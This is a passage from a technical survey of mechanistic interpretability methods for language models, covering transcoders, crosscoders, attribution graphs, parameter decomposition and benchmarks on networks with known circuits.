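The product in brackets is the same for every prompt. If the product is 0.3, latent i contributes 0.6 when its activation is 2 and nothing when its activation is 0.

Fixed weights like these let a researcher work out part of what a latent does without looking at any examples. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one latent in GPT-2 small's first MLP by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent seems to respond to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

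### Latents that write to several layers

Models often maintain or amplify the same information over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a new latent for it every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reduced this duplication with a cross-layer transcoder:

```
latents at layer ℓ    a^ℓ  =  JumpReLU( W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ )
rebuilt MLP output    ŷ^ℓ  =  Σ over ℓ' ≤ ℓ of  W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) · a^ℓ'

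loss  =  Σ_ℓ ‖ ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ ‖²  +  λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ )
```

x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and y^ℓ is the original MLP's output at that layer. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, and W_dec,i^ℓ is the concatenation of these vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the sparsity penalty is close to a count of the active latents when c is large.

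Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Crosscoders came slightly earlier. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they called a preliminary note. A crosscoder reads activations in several places, such as different layers of one model or the same layer in two models, and rebuilds all of them. With h^s for the activations in place s:

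```
latents         f     =  ReLU( Σ_s W_enc^s · h^s + b_enc )
rebuilt at s    ĥ^s   =  Σ_j f_j · d_j^s + b^s

loss                  =  Σ_s ‖ h^s − ĥ^s ‖²  +  λ Σ_j f_j · Σ_s ‖d_j^s‖
```

Each latent j has one activation, f_j, but a different decoder vector d_j^s in each place. If a feature stays in the residual stream from layer 3 to layer 10, a crosscoder can describe it with one latent that has eight decoder vectors, instead of eight separate latents.

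| | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers, or in several models | The same activations |

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. A crosscoder reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. It can show which features a network represents and where, but not how the network computes them.

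### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use the cross-layer transcoder to explain one prompt at a time. They do this in five steps:

1. **Swap the MLPs.** They replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction. The resulting replacement model can run on any prompt, but its errors build up from layer to layer, and its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts for the 18-layer model.
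2. **Freeze the other nonlinear parts.** They run the original model on the chosen prompt and store its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which are the numbers each layer divides by to keep activations on a standard scale. They then hold these values constant.
3. **Add the errors.** At every token and layer, they add whatever the transcoder missed, which is the real MLP output minus the reconstruction. This gives a local replacement model, whose activations and output exactly match the original's on that prompt.
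4. **Compute the graph.** Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's token embeddings, the errors and the candidate output tokens. An edge's strength is the source's activation times its total weight along all the linear paths to the target, including paths through the frozen attention.
5. **Prune it.** They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Because the frozen model is linear between latents, the edges into a latent add up exactly to its input before the JumpReLU. Suppose a latent's input is 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from another latent, 0.4 from a token embedding and 0.2 from an error node. A researcher can look up what activated the other latent, but can't trace the 0.2 further, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

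Pruning has to take indirect influence into account. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, the total influence over paths of every length is:

```
B  =  A + A² + A³ + …  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

For example, if latent P supplies 60% of the input to an output token and latent R supplies 50% of P's input, R's influence through P is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand.

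A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers also group similar latents by hand. One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents that promote their first letter, and these activate latents for "DAG" as a whole.

Because the graph describes the local replacement model, researchers test it by changing latents in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When they reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though both last digits were 9. But reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. They also point out that the direct edges will almost certainly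 pass such a test, because the intervention uses the same linear weights as the graph. A more informative test is whether the effects further along the path match the predictions.

### What "every layer" leaves out

This method is exhaustive because the transcoder covers every MLP layer and trains on general text, with no behaviour chosen in advance. Haiku's largest transcoder trained on about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Researchers can then use the same latents to study any prompt without further training.

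An attribution graph built from transcoders includes the information that attention moved, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, when Haiku chose "B" in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the correct option but didn't show how Haiku identified it as correct.

Error nodes are the other large gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal latents.

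VPD's decomposition has to work with its remainder switched off, whereas the local replacement model needs all of its error nodes to match the original model, and these take new values for every prompt. With this correction, even a transcoder whose latents never activated would match perfectly, because the error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP. The exact match in step 3 is therefore not evidence that the latents explain anything.

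The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the latents for being unable to answer would have been active without this suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found such latents by comparing prompts about real and invented people.

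A full set of latents also does not readily give a full account of how they connect, because many of the fixed weights between them have no effect in practice. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these, but it can also hide real inhibition, since a latent that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time as it. Ameisen and colleagues had some success when they restricted the analysis to latents active on addition problems, but they found most global connections hard to understand.

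### The same output by another computation

The main objection to transcoders is that they can match an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder's latents are hard to relate to the network's weights and nonlinearities because the transcoder has a different mathematical form. This makes it difficult to edit the weights precisely or to predict how the network will behave on data unlike the data studied. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function.

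The loss used to train cross-layer transcoders particularly favors this. Suppose a network's first MLP writes u = ReLU(x) and its second writes v = ReLU(u − 1). In the training data, x is always 0 or 2, so u is 0 or 2 and v is 0 or 1. A transcoder could follow the network's two steps, with one latent in each layer. Or it could use a single first-layer latent that activates at 2 when x is 2, and writes 1 times its activation to u and 0.5 times to v.

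| | Two latents, as in the network | One latent that writes to both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training data | 0 | 0 |
| Number active when x is 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Decoder length × activation, summed | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 × √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.24 |
| v if someone deletes u before the second layer | 0 | 1 |

The single latent has a lower sparsity penalty for any value of c, because an additional decoder vector adds less to the penalty than an additional active latent. But it omits the second step. When x is 1, the network gives v = 0, while the single latent gives v = 0.5. The single latent also wrongly predicts that v will remain after u is deleted.

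A longer computation is harder to flatten like this because a one-step version might need a separate latent for each combination of inputs. But few of those latents would be active at once, so the sparsity penalty would do little to prevent this. The main limit would be the number of latents in the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and one missing latent is less likely to interrupt the path. But in the per-layer version, the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is wrong if the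 original model works that way.

They also measured the problem more generally by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores, so these tests don't show that writing across layers makes the problem worse overall.

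### Latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) tested the objection on 13 open per-layer transcoders by comparing their Jacobians with those of the MLPs. A Jacobian lists how fast each output number changes with each input number, so two functions' Jacobians can differ even where their outputs agree. For example, at x = 2, ReLU(x − 1) and a function that always returns 1 both output 1, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of 0.

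In Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with four billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3 at the layer studied most closely. Almost all of this similarity came from "neuron features", latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. The other latents alone reached about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of latents, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of activations.

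Where a transcoder follows the MLP's computation, it has mostly relearned the neurons. This is awkward because researchers adopted transcoders as an alternative to neurons, which seemed to be the wrong units. The latents that match neurons can still strongly affect the model's behaviour. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing the contributions of the matching latents reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

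The remaining latents do detect real patterns in text. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the latent that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. The phrase appeared in that text 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. They also found latents for the colour red where Gemma 3 4B itself uses three neurons that each have several meanings. They are unsure whether the model represents these concepts separately or the transcoder has imposed the separation.

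In two open cross-layer transcoders, the latents that relied most on writing to later layers were the least similar to any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence seems weak because a latent for a feature spread across several layers should not resemble one neuron. The Jacobian result is stronger evidence, though it only concerns very small input changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions in the same way.

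### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Part of this objection doesn't apply to crosscoders, because they are only meant to describe activations. Researchers use them mainly to compare related models. For instance, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to snapshots of one model during training to track when features emerge and how they change.

The most common comparison is between a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model that developers make from it by fine-tuning. Each latent has one decoder vector for each model. Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of these vectors:

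```
Δ  =  ½ · ( 1 + ( ‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖ ) / max( ‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖ ) )
```

If the base and chat vectors have equal length, Δ is 0.5. If the base vector has length zero, Δ is 1, and the latent appears to represent something that only the chat model has. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can produce such latents even when both models have the feature. They describe two ways this happens.

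In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a latent's decoder vector for the base model to zero even though the feature is present in that model. If the latent's activation is 1 and the feature has strength b in a model, training minimises (b − d)² + λd over the decoder length d. This gives d = b − λ/2, or zero if b is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, but one of strength 0.15 in the base model gets zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of it is left in the reconstruction error.

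In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. A shared latent with activation 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate latents, each with activation 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, have the same total penalty, so the loss does not favor the single shared latent.

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't shrink vectors, and two latents use up more of that fixed number than one. To check the results, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

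They trained both versions on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. The original version classified 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed the check. Most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK version passed. These include latents that activate when a user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings or requests harmful instructions.

Minder and colleagues then added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, to see how closely the output matched the chat model's own. For the first nine tokens they measured in each response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two outputs, and the other half closed 6%. In the original version, Δ did not identify the latents that mattered.

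Even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding all its latents closed 59% of the gap, but using the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to mix more meanings, which makes them harder to interpret.

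### What is openly available

Anyone can now try these methods on a small open model without training the substitutes themselves. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reproduced and extended the circuit-tracing work in a collaboration between Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs, including error nodes, for a model with trained transcoders, and lets users test the graphs by changing latents.

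Several sets of transcoders are also public:

- The Gemma Scope series includes per-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, in the release known as Gemma Scope 2. One set for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 latents per layer.
- Hanna and colleagues released per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 models in 2025, with 163,840 latents per layer, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).
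- Open cross-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two much smaller models than Haiku.

Minder and colleagues have released their crosscoders and training code as well.

These releases mostly cover dense models, in which every token passes through each entire MLP. Most of the leading open models use a mixture of experts, which divides each layer into many small MLPs and sends a token through only a few of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that a transcoder be at least four times as wide as the layer it replaces. That width is rarely practical for mixture-of-experts layers because they have so many neurons, so Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on these models.

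## Tests on networks whose mechanisms are known

To calculate precision and coverage, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know. They can train a small network on a task so simple that they can work out the mechanisms by hand, or build a chosen circuit into a transformer. Developers of parameter decomposition have mostly used small trained networks, while developers of circuit search have mostly used transformers with built-in circuits, so their results are hard to compare.

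### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test uses the toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced. It compresses its input x with a matrix W, expands the result with the transpose of W, and tries to reproduce the input:

```
output  =  ReLU( Wᵀ · W · x + b )
```

With five features and two dimensions, the columns of W can form a regular pentagon. If the columns have length 1, a feature present at strength 1 also adds cos 72°, about 0.31, to the outputs for its two neighbours. The negative bias b and the ReLU remove this interference, so when only one feature is present, setting the other features' columns to zero hardly changes the output. The correct decomposition therefore has five rank-one pieces, one per column. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, cannot find them because W has rank 2 and the method returns at most two pieces.

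Braun and colleagues matched each column to the learned component closest to it in direction. They then recorded the cosine similarity of the two and the ratio of their lengths. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* repeats the test with SPD and adds a harder version, with an identity matrix (which copies its input unchanged) between the two steps. A perfect score is 1 in every column:

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
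|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The direction score measures coverage. It uses only the best match to each true column, so a decomposition with many extra, meaningless components could score just as well. Assessing precision requires checking the components that match no true column. In the five-feature network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available, and the 15 unneeded ones ended up with negligible weights.

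The identity matrix tests whether a method splits a mechanism more finely than the network does. The matrix here is two-dimensional and has rank 2, so a correct decomposition has two subcomponents for it that are important on nearly every input, plus the five for W. SPD found exactly these seven.

APD was also fragile on the smallest network. It worked there only after Braun and colleagues calculated attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blame the strong interference between five features represented in two dimensions. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds.

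### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The second test, compressed computation, uses the network mentioned earlier that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each of its 100 inputs is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps each input to a direction in a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. The 50 neurons form an MLP that takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. The network has to return x + ReLU(x) for every input x.

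Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components for the network's 100 functions, because some components stop being used during training. For each function, APD learned a component that used the same neurons as the original network. To test these components, they ran the network on an input with only feature 42 present and removed random halves of the components. The output barely changed when they kept the component for feature 42, and changed a lot when they removed it. On ordinary inputs the separation was less clean, because some components also helped compute the function for a second feature.

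SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and matched the original neurons more closely than APD did. APD split the output matrix by feature, while SPD treated it as a single rank-50 component. SPD's developers were originally unsure which answer was correct and decided after seeing SPD's result, so the comparison on this matrix was not a test against a known answer. Their reasons include a cleaner reconstruction of the network's computation and agreement with theoretical work they had not yet published.

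When the penalty on importance was too high, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per feature, as APD had done. Importances then fell well below 1, so a user could notice the problem without knowing the correct decomposition. When the penalty was too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same feature.

The third test spreads the 50 neurons over two MLPs, so that each function uses neurons in both. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer network. APD struggled with anything deeper. SPD also succeeded on a network with three MLPs of 17 neurons each, which computes 102 functions, but its results on these deeper networks depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, its subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and its developers don't know why.

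### What the compressed-computation network really computes

The network in these tests may not compute more functions than its layer has neurons, so the results may not show that parameter decomposition can find that many. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the network's good performance to an unintended feature of its design.

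The trained network appeared to use superposition, sharing its 50 neurons among all 100 functions. Its error was lower than that of a naive solution, which computes one function per neuron and ignores the other 50 functions. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, so the naive solution averages 1/12, or about 0.083.

However, the MLP had a second job. The residual connection is supposed to supply the x in x + ReLU(x), but the random directions for different inputs overlap slightly. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. Suppose two inputs overlap by 0.03, and only the first is present, at strength 1. The residual connection then adds 0.03 to the second output, where the correct value is 0. To get both outputs right, the MLP has to add 1 to the first and −0.03 to the second. In general, it has to produce:

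```
ReLU(x) + M·x,     with M = I − (overlaps between all pairs of input directions)
```

Bhagat and colleagues trained an MLP directly on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. To test whether M only helps training find a good solution that would then work without it, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its error immediately returned to the naive level. The advantage over the naive solution grew with the size of M's entries, up to about 0.03. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that matter most in M.

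This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the mixing term, but it doesn't fully explain the network, which is why the paper's title includes "probably". Weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone beat the naive solution, but they didn't do as well as the trained network's weights and looked different from them.

The finding only partly undermines the decomposition results. When only one feature is present, the MLP's input matrix acts only on that feature's direction, whatever the neurons do next, so one subcomponent per feature is still a reasonable decomposition of that matrix. But the experiment no longer shows that the methods can recover computation in superposition, which was the reason for building the network. Shi and colleagues conclude that beating a baseline's loss is not enough without checking the mechanism. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) similarly warns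 that a layer with far fewer neurons than features is consistent with several mechanisms.

### A replacement with a clearer answer

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the test in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

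The fourth power penalises large errors more. Suppose one network computes half the functions perfectly and has an error of 1 on the rest, while another has an error of 0.8 on all of them:

| | Average squared error | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Half perfect, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All functions somewhat wrong | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The squared error favours ignoring half the functions, and the real network trained with it learned 50 of the 100 and ignored the rest. The fourth power favours spreading the effort across all of them, and the network trained with it learned all 100 about equally well. The best solution without superposition had a loss about 26 times as high as that network's. Other exponents above 2 gave similar results.

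Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the feature is present. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix maps the active codeword to the matching output. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second feature. A simplified network with the same codewords and three adjustable numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

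They plan to test APD, SPD and other methods on this network. The right way to decompose its output matrix is debatable, even though its mechanisms are known. Splitting the matrix by neuron requires five to seven pieces for each active feature. Splitting it by output requires about one, but switching off the other pieces also removes the small interference that overlapping codewords cause. Which split is better depends on whether that interference counts as part of the computation.

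### A transformer that copies

Christensen and Smith tested SPD on a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. They trained it on random sequences of 64 tokens in which a special token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first special token. Suppose the sequence is "d k S m b … S". The answer is "m", and the network can find it only in two steps:

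1. In the first layer, "m" attends to the token before it and records that this was "S".
2. In the second layer, the final "S" attends to the token that carries this record and copies its identity.

Researchers call a head that does the second step an induction head. SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents for each matrix, but it used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, the second layer's value matrix, which moves the identity of "m". About five of the 11 were active on any given "m". Christensen and Smith explain that a single direction could not distinguish 128 possible tokens.

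Almost all the subcomponents were active only where the two steps require them. The main exception was the first layer's key subcomponent, which was also active on about 18% of unrelated tokens. Christensen and Smith checked the first step by removing the position information from the query for "m". The attention from "m" to the first "S" fell from 1.0 to 0.09, so the head finds the preceding token by its position.

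The decomposed network gave nearly the same outputs as the original, but its attention patterns matched closely only in the second layer, where the KL divergence was 0.002. In the first layer, it was 0.385. This difference may be harmless, because only the attention from "m" matters in that layer, and a token without an active query subcomponent spreads its attention evenly. Measuring the divergence for "m" separately would show whether the relevant attention also changed.

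In this test, the task determines what the two steps must be, but nobody wrote down the correct weights in advance. Christensen and Smith say most of their evidence comes from ablations.

### Transformers built to order

Tests of circuit search often use Tracr, a program that turns an algorithm into the weights of a transformer, so it is known which heads and MLPs take part. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these networks are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

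Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to implement the same circuits. They matched each part of the Tracr network to a part of the new one. During training, they replaced the activations of a matched pair of parts with their values on another input, and penalised the new network if its output differed from the Tracr network's.

Earlier researchers had stopped there, which meant that unassigned parts could still affect the output. Suppose the circuit should compute 3x + 2. The assigned part could compute it correctly while one unassigned part adds x and another subtracts it. The network would then pass every test on the assigned part, although the other two also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by also replacing the activations of unassigned parts and penalising any change in the output. The unassigned parts can still contribute a constant, and they may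 behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers, one of which implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on 16 of the others. ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which whole nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests against circuits identified by hand had left this difference unclear. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

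*MIB* reports scores for more methods, but on only one known circuit. Its developers trained a transformer with six layers of four heads each on the simplified indirect-object circuit. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. If the true edges have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the others have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the true edge ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

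The table compares these scores with the same methods' results on the same task in GPT-2 small. Nobody knows the exact circuit in that model, so the last column shows how much the behaviour of circuits of various sizes differs from the full model's. Lower values are better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
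| EAP, average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep, and information flow routes compares activations without any patching.

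The methods rank very differently in the two columns. Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 small but worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that this may be because it ran exact patching on fewer examples and because the method tests each edge separately. Average replacement values do well on the known circuit and poorly on GPT-2 small. The version of EAP-IG that performs best on average across *MIB*'s ordinary language models ranks near the middle on the known circuit.

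I would not read much into small differences in the AUROC column, because they come from only one network. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so a gap of 0.06 can arise by chance. Plain EAP also does better here than it did on InterpBench's 16 networks. At the best score, 0.81, a randomly chosen true edge ranks below a randomly chosen false one about a fifth of the time, so any threshold will give a circuit that omits true edges or includes false ones. In the 2026 comparison of three search methods mentioned earlier, most errors were omissions.

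Other recent results come from models with no known circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, compares RelP, a newer attribution method, with *MIB*'s baselines on Llama 3.1 models. It scores the methods by how the circuits they find behave, so it cannot measure how many true edges they recover.

### The missing scores for sparse dictionaries

Neither benchmark gives a recovery score for transcoders or crosscoders. Gupta and colleagues say known circuits would be a good test for sparse autoencoders too, because a dictionary should recover the values the circuit computes. They left this test out because each of their networks performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition.

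The closest evidence comes from a second set of tests in *MIB*, on ordinary language models. Its developers proposed an algorithm that the model might use for each task. In the one for multiple-choice questions, the model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. They then looked for the position variable among the model's neurons (here, the individual numbers in its residual stream) or among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. To test a candidate, they replaced its value with the value from another question and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts.

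In Gemma 2 2B, the predictions for position on a set of science questions were right 63% of the time with neurons and 54% with autoencoder latents, averaged over layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 69% and 55%. A method that learned its own directions for the variable, using the proposed algorithm as a guide, reached 76% in Gemma and 74% in Llama.

This result is disappointing for dictionaries, but it provides little evidence about transcoders. Autoencoders describe activations without replacing any computation, and the algorithm proposed for these models is a hypothesis, since nobody built it into them. A fair test of a transcoder would use a network with known MLP computations and check whether the latents respond to interventions as the original neurons do.

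### When several circuits are right

All these scores assume there is one right answer, but Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several circuits can fit one network equally well. In the earlier OR gate, for example, either head alone is as faithful a circuit as both together.

A low score does not always mean that the search failed. If two heads can do the same job and the reference circuit contains only the first, a search that returns the second gets a precision and coverage of zero, even though its circuit works. InterpBench largely avoids this problem because its training removes the influence of every part outside the chosen circuit. Real models are not trained this way, so some of the "errors" in comparisons with their manually identified circuits may be valid alternatives.

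Testing more combinations of ablations can rule out some of the alternatives. Parameter decomposition tests many combinations, and its parts must also add up to the network's weights. But its results can also be ambiguous. SPD found 50 subcomponents in the compressed-computation network's output matrix, and they have a definite meaning only as a group.

### From toys to language models

Success on toy networks shows that a method can find the right answer when the answer has the form its developers expect. The inputs to most of these networks are sparse and independent by design, which nearly guarantees distinct mechanisms for distinct inputs. Researchers want to find out whether a language model also divides up this way.

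The toy networks are also small. The largest one here computes 102 functions, whereas the decomposition of the four-layer language model has 9,972 live subcomponents. SPD scored almost perfectly on toy networks, but those results did not reveal that random ablations are too weak a test for language models.

Tuning also makes the scores look better, because researchers who know the answer can adjust the settings until the method finds it, as APD's developers did. SPD relies less on tuning against a known answer, because its own results can reveal a bad setting.

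Failures on toy networks are more informative than successes, as long as researchers can see the cause. For example, a simplicity loss that shrinks components in a toy network would do so in a network of any size, so SPD's developers had good reason to drop it. A bad score without a clear cause is less informative, as exact patching shows.

### A test of both approaches

No published study appears to have run both parameter decomposition and targeted circuit search on the same known network. The existing networks are poorly suited to this comparison. Each InterpBench transformer performs only one task, so a search targeted at that task in effect covers the whole network. The toy networks for parameter decomposition have many mechanisms, but most have no attention heads and only one or two layers, so there is little for a circuit search to find.

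A suitable network would have many known mechanisms that share heads and neurons. Some should be rare and some redundant, and the testers should choose behaviours for the targeted search without looking at the full list. The search's coverage of the network would then depend on how much those behaviours involve:

```
coverage by search  =  (share of mechanisms that the chosen behaviours use)
                       × (share of those mechanisms that the search finds)
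```

Suppose a network has 20 mechanisms, the chosen behaviours use ten of them, and the search finds nine of those ten. The search then covers 45% of the network's mechanisms. A decomposition that finds 14 of the 20 covers 70%, even though it finds a smaller share of the mechanisms it looks for. With the same 90% success rate, the search would reach 70% only if the chosen behaviours used at least 16 of the 20 mechanisms.

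The testers would also need a way to compare different kinds of parts. A search returns heads and the edges between them, while a decomposition returns directions inside weight matrices. InterpBench specifies its circuits only at the level of heads and MLPs, and in its indirect-object network, each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer, which is too coarse for checking whether a rank-one subcomponent is correct. One solution would be to disable known mechanisms, alone or together, and compare the network's real output with each method's predictions. The testers would still need to check precision separately, because a method could predict the effects well and also report many parts that the network never uses.

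## Finding the circuit for one behaviour inside a full decomposition

Researchers can also run a targeted search on a full decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with the four-layer language model, using VPD's subcomponents as the candidate parts instead of attention heads. Their results made them doubt many of the small circuits other researchers have published.

### Narrowing the decomposition to one word

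On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". VPD's importances cover everything the model predicts at every token, not just this prediction. The average is 205 subcomponents per token, so the three tokens "The princess lost" would need about 600, and many of those may have little to do with "her".

To find the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the model and its subcomponents and trained new importances for this one prompt:

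1. Run VPD's importance network on the prompt. Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 are candidates, and each starts at the value it already has.
2. Mask the subcomponents, both at random and adversarially, and measure the probability of "her" after "lost".
3. Adjust the importances to raise that probability while keeping as few subcomponents as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in this case 2,000 times.

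```
loss  =  0.5 · ( −log p_random )  +  0.5 · ( −log p_adversarial )  +  0.09 · importance
```

Here p_random and p_adversarial are the probabilities of "her" under the two kinds of mask, and the last term is VPD's usual importance penalty. −log p is about 0.81 when p is 0.443 and 7.6 when p is 0.0005, so one very damaging set of masks can outweigh the reduction in the penalty from dropping many subcomponents.

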